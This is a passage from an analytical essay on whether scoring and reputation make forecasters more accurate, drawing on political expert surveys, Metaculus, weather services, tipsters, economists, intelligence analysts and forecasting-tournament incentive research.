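The experts gave a 98% chance that the administration would suspend at least one prosecution over the 2020 election or the Capitol riot. The correction barely changed this, and on his first day in office, Trump ordered prosecutors to drop the riot cases. The experts gave a 50% chance that the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on the chamber's procedures, would lose the job by June 2025. The correction lowered this to 14%, and she kept the job. They also gave a 63% chance that the administration would fire tens of thousands of civil servants. The correction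 lowered this to just under 30%, but the administration fired about 25,000 recently hired workers within weeks.

The experts' own medians average 0.26 on these three events, and the corrected medians average about 0.35. Three events are far too few to judge the method, but they show how it can fail. The curve comes from a period when such threats were rarely carried out, so it will be too optimistic if a government carries out more of them.

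Another forecast is hard to score because it had no resolution rule. The experts gave a 75% chance that the administration would direct the Justice Department to investigate Joe Biden "or another leading Democrat". The department has since prosecuted Letitia James, the Democratic attorney general of New York, who may or may not count as a leading Democrat. A similar Metaculus question covers only current or former presidents and vice-presidents, top congressional leaders and people who prosecuted Trump's impeachments. It was still open in August 2026.

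In February 2025 Bright Line Watch began putting the same questions, with the same background information and resolution criteria, to its experts and to forecasters on Metaculus, who compete for prizes. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) reports that the experts' median chance of Trump invoking the Insurrection Act before 2026 was 51%, against 20% on Metaculus. The Act allows a president to use troops inside the country. For Trump adjourning Congress, the medians were 40% and 8%. Trump did neither. The experts score 0.52 and 0.32 on these two questions, and the Metaculus forecasters 0.08 and 0.01.

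The correction removed most of the difference between the groups. The two largest remaining gaps were on whether the Senate would confirm Kash Patel as FBI director and whether either chamber of Congress would pass new restrictions on voting. Metaculus forecasters gave both events higher probabilities than the corrected expert forecasts did, and both happened. The Patel question was a little unfair to the experts, because his chances improved while the survey was under way.

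The September 2025 survey, described in Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025), asked about events that might happen before the end of 2026. The table lists the forecasts stated in the report's text and where each stood in August 2026.

| Event | Experts' median | Corrected median | Metaculus | Happened by August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
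| Suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court | 50% | 14% | – | No |
| Use of the Insurrection Act | 65% | 30% | – | No |
| A US citizen sent to a prison abroad | 70% | 41% | 23% | No |
| Major economic data altered or delayed | 80% | 65% | 59% | No |
| Law enforcement told not to enforce a court order | – | 53% | 63% | No |
| Attempt to revoke a naturalised American's citizenship for later conduct | – | 53% | 60% | Yes |
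| Normal procedures overridden to pursue a critic of the president | – | 41% | 67% | Yes |

Assuming that none of them happens by the end of the year, the correction helped on all four events for which both medians are available. It hurt on the last event, where the curve lowers the original median from 70% to 41%. On the five events with a Metaculus figure, the corrected experts score 0.58 and Metaculus 0.43. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.50, so neither group looks impressive, but there are only a few questions here, and people were especially uncertain about them.

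Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, 11 of 37 tracked events (30%) had already happened, with more than four months to go. The rate was 22% among the 69 events used to derive the correction. The two lists contain different questions, so the higher rate is only weak evidence that the correction has become too strong. Bright Line Watch still applied it in the July 2026 survey.

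Scoring and prizes did not stop Metaculus forecasters from overlooking news that had already settled two questions. They gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign within the required time after leaving active duty, although a former vice admiral had done so months earlier. They also gave 13% to a question about government contracts for the president's donors, although an existing contract already met its conditions. Metaculus resolved both questions as yes after two AI forecasting systems, FutureSearch and Preseen, pointed out the evidence.

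These surveys come closest to testing scored against unscored forecasts on the same questions. Tetlock's study, the pundit records and Little's original 69 events have no scored group, so they can show how inaccurate unscored experts are but not how much scoring would have helped. Metaculus has since added a $10,000 prize fund. According to *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), $2,500 of it rewards forecasts on dates that match the expert surveys, to allow a direct comparison.

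Even if Metaculus forecasters were clearly more accurate, scoring might not be the reason. They chose to take part, many have years of practice, and they can update their forecasts whenever they like, while the political scientists answer only once. Bright Line Watch could test the effect of scoring much better by sending a randomly chosen half of its experts their scores.

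## Do professions that score their forecasts predict better?

Some professions have scored their own forecasts for decades, while others almost never do. Some subjects are easier to predict than others, so the fairest comparisons are between people who forecast the same kind of thing for different employers or audiences.

### Rain forecasts from the government and The Weather Channel

The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965. According to Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler's *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), meteorology is unique in having such large sets of closely evaluated forecasts. By 1967 the service's central region had a printout of past results that forecasters could use to improve. Murphy and Winkler concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that weather forecasters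 could give well-calibrated probabilities.

The scores have mild consequences. The National Weather Service (2022) tells managers to keep individual forecasters' scores confidential. Managers may treat a score as a sign of excellence or of a need to improve, and a very good score can count towards an award. But a National Weather Service policy directive prohibits using scores to set the criteria for rating someone's forecasts. Forecasters therefore get plenty of feedback but have little money or public reputation at stake.

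Scoring did not stop weather forecasters from thinking about their audience. Murphy and Winkler surveyed 689 National Weather Service forecasters in 1972. *Probability Forecasts* (1974) reported that about half were affected by how they thought the public interpreted their forecasts. Some moved their probabilities towards a definite yes or no, and others towards the usual frequency of rain.

The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, had a larger problem. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 of the channel's forecasts for 42 US locations from November 2004 to January 2006 with the weather that followed. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The 20% forecast was its most common same-day forecast, at over a quarter of the total.

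Forecasting 20% when the true chance is 5.5% adds 2 × (0.20 − 0.055)² = 0.042 to the expected Brier score, raising it from 0.104 to 0.146. Doing this regularly would hurt a forecaster in a tournament, but the channel's viewers didn't use Brier scores to judge its forecasts.

Meteorologists call this overstatement the *wet bias*. Nate Silver explains in *The Signal and the Noise*, in a passage reproduced on Robert Sharp's blog, that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but don't mind an unexpectedly sunny day. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told Silver that the company would "probably be in trouble" with "zero bias in precipitation".

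Bickel and Kim, who also consulted Rose, suggest that the cause was the channel's software. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software adjusted the probabilities to match. It seems to have treated all probabilities below 30% as nearly equivalent, since they all counted as dry.

The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The channel's forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, which fits the software explanation. But people who get wet after a 60% forecast have little reason to complain, so a company worried about complaints would also mainly inflate low forecasts. The same-day overstatement was larger from April to September, at 8.6 percentage points compared with 2.9 in the colder months, but this fits both explanations because thunderstorms and outdoor plans are both more common in summer.

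The channel was more clearly trying to please its audience when it avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. That is quite a strong forecast, since it is more than twice the average frequency of rain, but the channel believed viewers would take it to mean that the forecaster didn't know.

### A larger comparison

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) covers forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. In the table, a positive error means a provider overstated the chance of rain. Always forecasting the average frequency of rain, about 22%, would have given a Brier score of about 0.34.

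| Season and days ahead | Weather Service error, in points | Weather Channel error, in points | Weather Service Brier score (converted) | Weather Channel Brier score (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–March, 1 day | −1.7 | +3.2 | 0.180 | 0.196 |
| October–March, 2 days | −3.1 | +1.5 | 0.202 | 0.214 |
| October–March, 3 days | −5.0 | −2.0 | 0.228 | 0.248 |
| April–September, 1 day | −3.0 | +0.6 | 0.220 | 0.228 |
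| April–September, 2 days | −4.5 | −0.2 | 0.242 | 0.246 |
| April–September, 3 days | −6.0 | −2.6 | 0.266 | 0.274 |

The Weather Service was slightly more accurate in every row. Some of its advantage came from timing, because its forecasts for the western states covered a period that began up to three hours sooner. It was still more accurate in the Northeast, where the timing was identical.

The Weather Service also had the larger bias, underpredicting rain. Part of this bias comes from how the study treated missing figures. The Service's website showed no figure when the chance of rain was 0%, and usually none when it was 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. If three in ten forecasts were really unpublished 10% forecasts, they would account for 3 percentage points of the bias.

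The Weather Channel's overstatement of rain in forecasts one day ahead in the warmer months fell from 6.4 points in the earlier study to 0.6 in the later one. Outside grading may have helped. One of the three researchers, Eric Floehr, runs a firm that checks weather forecasts, and ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) describes how he found that commercial forecasts overstated rain while the Weather Service's did not. But the channel may have changed its software for other reasons, and the two studies covered different places. The later study also left out same-day forecasts, which had the worst bias.

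The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring as well as it first appears to. Both organisations forecast an equally predictable subject and found out the next day whether it had rained, so they differed mostly in what their audiences rewarded. The Weather Channel published rain forecasts nine days ahead, and its forecasts for days eight and nine were worse than simply stating the average frequency of rain. A service judged on accuracy would have had good reason to leave them out.

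### Local television

Local television has a worse reputation. The World's *bad weather* (2013) describes a study in which J. D. Eggleston and his fifth-grade daughter recorded the evening forecasts of every local network in their part of Missouri for seven months and also tracked the Weather Service. According to a passage from Silver's book quoted by a reader on Econlib (2014), it failed to rain about a third of the time when a Kansas City meteorologist said rain was certain. Graph Paper Diaries' *the signal and the noise chapter 4* (2016) reports Silver's figures for how often it rained after a forecast of 100%, which were about 98% for the Weather Service, 92% for The Weather Channel and 68% for local television.

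The Kansas City figure probably comes from few storms. It rained on 13.7% of days, which would be about 29 days over seven months, and the stations were all forecasting the same weather. The percentage of correct forecasts is also an unfair measure of the stations. *Freakonomics NY Times column evaluates forecasting performace of Kansas City TV stations*, a post by McGinnis, quotes the finding that their rain forecasts were right about 85% of the time one day ahead, whereas always predicting no rain would have been right 86.3% of the time. But someone who always predicts no rain is as little help as Anna, who gave every day a 30% chance. A station that predicts most of the rainy days and adds a few false alarms can be more useful even if it is right less often.

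Television forecasters sometimes understate rain. In *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) collected about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City and could grade the rain forecasts of two media outlets. Both understated rain, which fell about 12% of the time when they gave a 0% chance. The other outlets used phrases too vague to grade, such as "kind of crummy". Brooks and colleagues also cite Driscoll (1988), who found little difference in accuracy between television forecasters and the Weather Service.

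Commercial pressure doesn't push forecasts in one predictable direction, but it does give stations goals that compete with accuracy. Next TV's *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?* estimates that news brings in 35% to 40% of a typical station's revenue and that weather accounts for about 30% of that, or more than a tenth of the total. Many stations found that long-range forecasts and dramatic warnings attracted viewers.

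### Football tipsters and bookmakers

Sport allows a closer comparison than weather because bookmakers and newspaper tipsters predict the same games and learn the results at the same time. Bookmakers lose money if their odds are badly wrong, but tipsters rarely lose anything for a bad prediction.

Spann and Skiera (2009) compared prediction markets, betting odds and tipsters over three seasons of the top German football league. The market and the odds were about equally accurate, each picking the right result in just over half of the matches. The tipsters were right in roughly 43%. Forrest and Simmons (2000) found that British newspaper tipsters did better than random guesses but no better than always picking the home team.

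Some of the gap arises because odds and market prices combine information from many people and can change until kick-off, while newspapers have to print their tips earlier. But the odds were public, and tipsters could have improved their results by about ten percentage points by copying the bookmakers' favourites, so lack of information is a poor excuse. Readers may still prefer a tipster with opinions to one who backs the favourite every week.

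### Doctors and share analysts

Doctors often don't find out whether they were right. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) asked doctors to estimate the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 patients who had come to a clinic with a cough, and checked the estimates against chest X-rays. Fewer than a quarter of the patients given a probability close to 90% had pneumonia.

The doctors were clearly overstating the risk, but this isn't good evidence about scoring, because the study had no comparable group of doctors who received scores. Doctors are usually contrasted with weather forecasters, whose job is easier in at least one respect, since it rains on about a fifth of days but few people with a cough have pneumonia. Doctors also have a reason to lean towards the more dangerous diagnosis, much as broadcasters may lean towards rain. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic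 intelligence*, point out that a doctor is unlikely to question the original forecast if the patient recovers. Treatment hides the error, a problem that meteorologists don't have.

Share analysts make scored and largely unscored forecasts about the same companies. Ranking services compare analysts on how close their earnings forecasts came to the earnings that companies report each quarter. Analysts also publish target prices, usually for a year ahead, which are checked much less. Bradshaw, Brown and Huang (2013) studied target prices from 2000 to 2009. The targets implied returns about 15 percentage points higher than investors got, and the average error was 45%. Only 38% of shares were at or above their target at the end of the year, although 64% had reached it at some point.

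The last two figures show why an unscored forecast is easy to defend. An analyst can count a target as met if the share price touched it for a day in March, even if the price had halved by December. Bradshaw and his co-authors also found that analysts differed very little in how consistently they set accurate targets, so investors would gain little by following those with the best records.

Share prices, however, are much harder to predict than earnings, and companies often tell analysts roughly what earnings to expect. That could explain most of the difference in accuracy, but it can't easily explain the optimism, since an unpredictable price should produce errors in both directions. The forecasts may look optimistic partly because the market fell during the period, but analysts also work for firms that profit when clients buy shares.

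### Intelligence analysts who did well without scores

The best counterexample is a study of Canadian intelligence analysts. Mandel and Barnes graded 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in the government's strategic intelligence unit made about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. One typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

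The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.148 (converted). Mandel and Barnes calculated that the forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's study. More experienced analysts separated likely from unlikely events better than junior ones, whereas experience made no difference among Tetlock's experts.

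The analysts were well calibrated, and when they erred, they were too cautious. Events they considered likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. This excess caution was greater on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. A correction that turned 75% into 90%, and 90% into 100%, cut the typical gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

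The analysts don't seem to have received scores for these forecasts at the time. Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organisations seldom keep score of their forecasts, and they link the analysts' caution to a lack of systematic feedback. Two outside experts coded the outcomes for the study. The analysts included probabilities only in the internal versions of their reports, so the officials who read the finished versions had no numbers to check.

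The analysts did face constant review. A manager reviewed each forecast and had the final say on whether it counted as one. Analysts usually consulted other experts and officials while drafting, and had to defend their conclusions to people who might disagree. This is process accountability to several sceptical audiences, which is fairly close to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability. Tetlock's experts, by contrast, answered anonymously.

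But the review may not be what made the forecasts accurate, since a single manager's approval is a weak guarantee of good reasoning. Intelligence reviewers often disagree about what good reasoning looks like. In *Better Together*, 15 people used US intelligence standards to rate the reasoning in 64 reports. Individual raters were unreliable, and the paper recommends using at least three for each report. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the profession adopted its standards without systematically testing them, on the word of respected insiders.

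The Canadian analysts may also have had easier questions than Tetlock's experts. Tetlock chose his questions, while the analysts decided which judgements to write down and could leave out the ones they had no idea about. Very few of their forecasts fell between 40% and 60%. About 16% of their forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" that were too vague to convert into a number. Mandel and Barnes then set aside a fifth of the remaining forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous.

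These exclusions explain only part of the success. Counting the vague forecasts as 50% raised the average Brier score to 0.194, and giving partial credit for the ambiguous outcomes raised it to 0.180 (both converted). The events were fairly evenly split between those that occurred and those that didn't, so the questions weren't all about remote dangers that never happened. Someone who always stated the overall frequency would have scored 0.48. The forecasts covered a year at most, and experts on a region may know a good deal about a period that short.

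Mandel and Barnes respond to the suspicion that the analysts' questions were easy by pointing out that the analysts were most cautious on the hard ones, where people usually become overconfident. This is a good argument that easy questions didn't cause the caution. It doesn't show that the questions were as hard as Tetlock's, which would require both groups of forecasters to answer the same questions.

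The Canadian analysts, like the political scientists at Bright Line Watch, knew their subject but gave probabilities that were wrong in a consistent direction, although the analysts' errors were much smaller.

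## When do scores and reputation make forecasts worse?

The Weather Channel had reasons unrelated to the weather to overstate the chance of rain, and scored forecasters can have similar reasons to misstate their beliefs. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to be honest only if they want the best expected score. Many instead want to win first prize or become well known, and either goal can lead them to give forecasts they don't believe.

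### Prizes for finishing first

Suppose Emma and Farid both believe that an event is 70% likely, and whoever gets the better Brier score on it wins a prize. If both say 70%, they tie and a coin toss decides the winner. If Emma says 71% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%. Her expected score gets worse by only 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002.

Farid can respond with 72%, Emma with 73%, and so on until both say 100%. Neither can then improve their chance of winning, because anyone who drops below 100% wins only if the event doesn't happen. Their expected scores worsen from 0.42 to 0.60. The organiser, who wanted to know how likely the event was, learns only that both think it more likely than not.

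With more contestants, some do better by betting against the rest. Suppose ten people believe 70%. If they all say 100%, each has a 10% chance of the prize, but one who switches to 0% wins it outright 30% of the time. The contest can settle with seven people saying 100% and three saying 0%, since each then has a 10% chance and nobody gains by switching. Their average expected score is 0.84, which is twice as bad as if they had all said 70% and worse than if they had always said 50%. But their ten forecasts still average 70%, so a contest can make individual forecasts worse without making the crowd's average worse.

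In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that forecasters who care about both their own score and beating someone else's should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. They also note that this exaggeration can make well-calibrated people look overconfident. So Carla, who said 90% on days when it rained 60% of the time, might have misjudged the weather or been trying to beat Ben.

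Contestants do behave this way. In 2017 the statistician Andrew Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors in a contest to forecast American college basketball games, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes his explanation. He modelled the games and the other entries, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Modelling the other entries did nothing to improve his basketball forecasts.

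### Do more questions solve the problem?

Forecasters gain less from exaggerating when a contest has many questions, because luck on any one question matters less. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* simulated a five-question contest in which one forecaster, who always knew the true range of outcomes, competed against 30 others. When that forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With more than about ten questions, distorting any one forecast helped much less.

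But Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that adding questions to a competition does not always make honesty the best strategy. A forecaster who is well ahead has a reason to understate their confidence, because cautious forecasts protect the lead.

Suppose a contest has 100 questions, and Emma knows which answer to each is likelier and that it has a 60% chance of being right. Her rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If she honestly says 60%, she wins outright when at least 56 of the likelier answers are right, which has an 82% chance. If she says 51%, she needs only 51 of them to be right, which has a 97% chance. Her best strategy for winning is therefore to report forecasts close to 50%, which hides nearly everything she knows.

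Monroe and colleagues also prove that two rivals will forecast roughly honestly if they are evenly matched and each is unsure what the other will forecast. They doubt that this extends to a large group of good forecasters, because each has to beat the luckiest of the others and so has a reason to exaggerate. They suggest that organisers reveal less of the leaderboard during a contest, so that forecasters don't know whether they are ahead or behind.

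Witkowski and colleagues tried to design a contest without these problems. They prove that no contest can always give people a strict reason to be honest if it picks the winner without any element of chance. Their solution is a lottery. Everyone starts with an equal chance of the prize, and the organiser raises or lowers each person's chance according to how their score compares with the average of the others. For two people, Emma's chance is

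½ + ½ × (Emma's score − Farid's score),

where each score is 1 minus half the Brier score, so higher is better. If Emma says 71% when she and Farid both believe 70%, her chance of winning now falls from 50% to 49.995%.

The lottery encourages honest forecasts, but it is poor at finding the best forecaster. With ten contestants, nobody can have more than a 20% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second design, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. But the design guarantees an incentive for honesty only if learning one answer would not change anyone's beliefs about the others. Questions about different states in the same presidential election would break this condition.

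### Scores that reward something else

Even forecasters who care only about their own score may have reasons to mislead. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), Good Judgment Open averages a forecaster's scores over the days that a question is open. Suppose a prime minister has a 10% chance of resigning within two weeks, and will otherwise certainly stay for the rest of the year. If the prime minister resigns, the question closes and those two weeks make up the whole score. Otherwise, they make up only about 4% of it. A high early forecast therefore hurts the forecaster's score only slightly if it is wrong and improves it a lot if it is right.

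The best forecast for the first two weeks is 74%, with an expected score of 0.05, compared with 0.16 for an honest 10% (both converted). The paper cites a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the crowd's early forecasts looked too high. It doesn't suggest that people consciously raised their forecasts. Forecasters who learn from their scores could pick up the habit without knowing why it works.

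Average scores also give people a reason to avoid hard questions. Someone whose average Brier score is 0.32 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. Points for participation instead reward people for answering many questions with little thought. The Astral Codex Ten post *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) estimated that under the Metaculus points system of the time, someone who guessed every ten seconds could earn about 90 times as many points as someone who spent an hour on each question. According to the post, the leaderboard still included many excellent forecasters, perhaps because few people cared enough to exploit the system.

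Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* reports that nine of the ten top-ranked Metaculus forecasters had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster said they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, because "it's better for me not to share".

Some people may go further and spread false information. In 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist who investigated thought the pollster mainly wanted to fool the press and also wanted to move the betting market.

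### Herding and exaggeration

Most professional forecasters aren't in a contest with published rules, but they still want clients and employers to think they are good at forecasting. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) compare two theories of how this desire affects the forecasts they give.

In the first, clients judge a forecaster's talent by comparing the forecast with the outcome. Suppose the economy usually grows by 2%, and an economist has private evidence that points to 4%. The evidence is unreliable, so the economist gives it half the weight and expects 3%. Clients who assume the forecast is honest can infer from a 3% forecast that the evidence pointed to 4%, and will later judge the economist by how close that evidence was to actual growth. The economist expects 3% growth, so would look better if clients thought the evidence had pointed to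 3%. Forecasting 2.5% gives that impression, so the economist moves the forecast towards the usual 2%.

Clients may eventually understand this and adjust. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then stop leaning towards the usual figure but become imprecise. The economist might be able to tell clients that growth will be above average, but not by how much.

In the second theory, only the forecaster who comes closest wins anything. Our economist would then have a reason to forecast more than 3%, because fewer rivals would choose those numbers and share the prize. The same incentive led three of the ten contestants to say 0%, and it makes forecasts spread too far apart.

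Forecasters who want a good reputation can make forecasts that are too similar when the audience evaluates everyone, and too different when it notices only the winner.

### Economists who sign their forecasts

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) looked for these effects among professional economists. In their model, an employer rewards a forecaster for accuracy and for the publicity that comes from making the best forecast. Forecasters all predict the average outcome if only accuracy matters, but if only publicity matters, their forecasts spread out to match the probabilities of the outcomes, even though they all have the same information and agree on what is most likely. For example, if growth has a 5% chance of reaching 5%, then 5% of economists will predict it.

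To test the model, Laster and colleagues collected 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that names the contributing firms and honours the most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner. Forecasts by industrial corporations, which use them mainly for their own planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points. Those by independent forecasters, who benefit most from publicity, differed by 0.82 points and had the largest errors. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, a similar study by Mitchell and Pearce of a *Wall Street Journal* panel, also found signs that independents made more radical predictions than economists at financial institutions.

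The consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms beat it from 1977 to 1986, but none of those four beat it from 1987 to 1995. Nearly all the firms could probably have improved their accuracy by copying the previous month's consensus, yet many didn't.

These results fit the publicity theory, but independents may also be less skilled or more overconfident. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), whose study Laster and colleagues discuss, found that when forecasters raised their interest-rate forecast by 0.1 points relative to the previous month's consensus, their error rose by 0.056 to 0.079 points. On average, more than half of a departure from the consensus was therefore a mistake. Ehrbeck and Waldmann thought the forecasters were sincerely overconfident.

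In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that as economists became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. The study used *Business Week*'s annual forecasts for 1971 to 1992, which included 118 economists, according to The University of Chicago Magazine. Lamont argued that age shouldn't affect forecasts if economists care only about accuracy, and took the pattern as a sign that reputation matters, since established economists may feel freer to stand out.

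The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual forecasts without names, so forecasters can't build a public reputation by taking part. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test on this survey and contradicted his results. It argues that a difference in method between this survey and the *Business Week* survey Lamont used can explain both findings. Anonymity could be part of the explanation, but *Business Week* and the Philadelphia Fed also recruited different economists and asked them at different times.

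Another comparison suggests that publicity has a limited effect. If economists exaggerate in opposite directions to stand out, their exaggerations should largely cancel out in the consensus, so the consensus should beat individuals by more when economists sign their forecasts. In the *Blue Chip* survey, which names its forecasters, the consensus's typical error was 22% lower than the average forecaster's. Laster and colleagues report that Zarnowitz and Braun (1993) found an advantage of 23% to 27% in the anonymous survey that the Philadelphia Fed later took over. The two studies cover different years and forecast horizons, but the anonymous economists seem to have trailed the consensus by just as much. Ordinary differences of opinion and overconfidence probably explain most of the gap.

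### A stake in the outcome

A forecaster who will gain or lose from the event itself may use the forecast as insurance. Suppose a manager will get a $100 bonus if a project finishes on time, and believes the chance of that is 70%. The company also pays the manager for accuracy, at $100 × (1 − half the Brier score). An honest forecast of 70% earns the manager $191 if the project is on time and $51 if it is late, while a forecast of 50% earns $175 or $75. A risk-averse manager may forecast 50%, accepting a lower average ($145 instead of $149) to earn more if the project is late.

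A manager who had no other money and valued money by its logarithm, a common way to model risk aversion, would choose exactly 50%. A manager with savings would hedge less. The company could avoid the problem by asking someone who doesn't receive the bonus.

Unlike hedging against a feared outcome, some pressures push forecasts towards the outcome people want. Laster and colleagues report that Ito (1990) found exchange-rate forecasts biased towards outcomes that would help the forecaster's employer. This might reflect wishful thinking or pressure from the firm. Laster and colleagues found little sign of the bias in growth forecasts, but this is a weak test because most firms benefit from growth.

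People may also use a forecast to influence a decision. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set up play-money markets on whether reviews of six books would be popular. Only 44% of the blog's earlier book reviews had received enough "likes" to count as popular, but all six markets were priced above that. Alexander suspected that readers were buying "yes" to vote for the books they wanted reviewed. Other traders could have corrected the prices, but they would have had to tie up their play money for a year for a small profit.

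### Abandoning a reliable rule

Incentives can make forecasts worse even when people sincerely want to be accurate. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people offered money for correct judgements were less likely to use the rule they had been given, and they did worse than people offered none. Suppose such a rule is right 70% of the time and nothing better is available. Someone who tries to beat it by looking for a pattern that isn't there, and so overrides it at random in three cases out of ten, will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

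Copying the consensus economic forecast is a similar rule, dull but hard to beat. Process accountability could help in such cases by making people justify each departure from the rule. Tournament organisers can instead reward accuracy whether or not a forecast is original, although this produces many copies of the crowd's forecast.

### Accuracy or attention

Ranking doesn't always do net harm. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the outcome-accountable forecasters saw their ranks and still did best. There were many questions and no large prize for coming first, so any temptation to exaggerate was evidently weaker than the benefits of outcome accountability.

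Accountability rewards accuracy when it counts every forecast, including the bad ones, and when a slightly better score brings a slightly better reward. A Brier score averaged over a fixed set of questions does both, as does the confidential feedback that the National Weather Service gives its forecasters. A large prize for the best score also counts every forecast, but it can reward a risky forecast more than an accurate one.

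Laster and colleagues note that journalists have good reason to profile the year's most accurate economist but little reason to name the worst, because firms volunteer their forecasts and could stop providing them. An economist who predicts a recession every year will usually be wrong, with little harm to their reputation, but may be the only one who is right when a recession comes.

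## Does scoring improve forecasters or only identify the good ones?

An economist can become a better forecaster by studying a record of their hits and misses and changing bad habits. An organiser can also use the record to decide whose forecasts to trust, but this doesn't improve anyone's forecasting.

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training made forecasts in the Good Judgment Project about 10% more accurate, as did working in teams or markets instead of alone. They put the gain from better methods of combining forecasts at about 35% over a plain average. The project scored everyone in these comparisons, so they don't measure the effect of scoring itself. Measuring its effect on individuals requires other evidence, such as whether people got better as their scores accumulated.

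### Learning from feedback

Laboratory experiments suggest that people can learn to be better calibrated, at least for a while. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave participants 45 minutes of calibration training, followed by 22 hour-long test sessions. Stone and Opel (2000) used six two-hour sessions. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) write in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that both programmes reduced overconfidence somewhat, but the benefits faded and didn't extend far beyond the kind of task people had trained on.

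Moore and colleagues followed 2,860 of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters over three years. They took the answer the forecaster thought most likely in each of nearly 500,000 forecasts, and compared the stated probabilities with how often those answers were right. The project had randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without an hour of training before the season.

| Group | Average confidence | Answers correct | Overconfidence, in points |
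|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training halved the overconfidence of people working alone, mostly by making them less confident, and the benefit lasted all season. Working in teams helped mostly by making people right more often.

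Forecasters in their first, second and third years were about equally well calibrated, so additional years of scoring don't seem to have improved their calibration. Moore and colleagues report in their results that calibration improved within a single year, but say in their discussion that they found no evidence of this. They say calibration was good from the outset. The project didn't calculate any scores until ten questions had closed, so the forecasters probably didn't owe their good initial calibration to the tournament's feedback.

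The forecasters may have been careful because they knew they would be scored, because the website made them give a probability to every possible answer, or because they were well-educated volunteers. The study had no unscored group, so we can't separate these explanations. Even with feedback, the forecasters were still overconfident in some forecasts. They said they were certain in 7.8% of forecasts, but were right in only 84% of those.

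Better calibration could also have improved scores only slightly. If every forecast by the untrained people working alone had been 4.3 percentage points too confident, this would have added only 2 × 0.043², or about 0.004, to their Brier scores. Real errors vary between forecasts, so the actual increase was somewhat larger, but still small.

There is one hint that practice helped in other ways. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* reports that scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions of the tournament's first two years, but at only 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50. Practice may have let forecasters with lower reasoning scores catch up. But the later questions were different, and reasoning ability may have mattered less on them.

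### Updating and time spent

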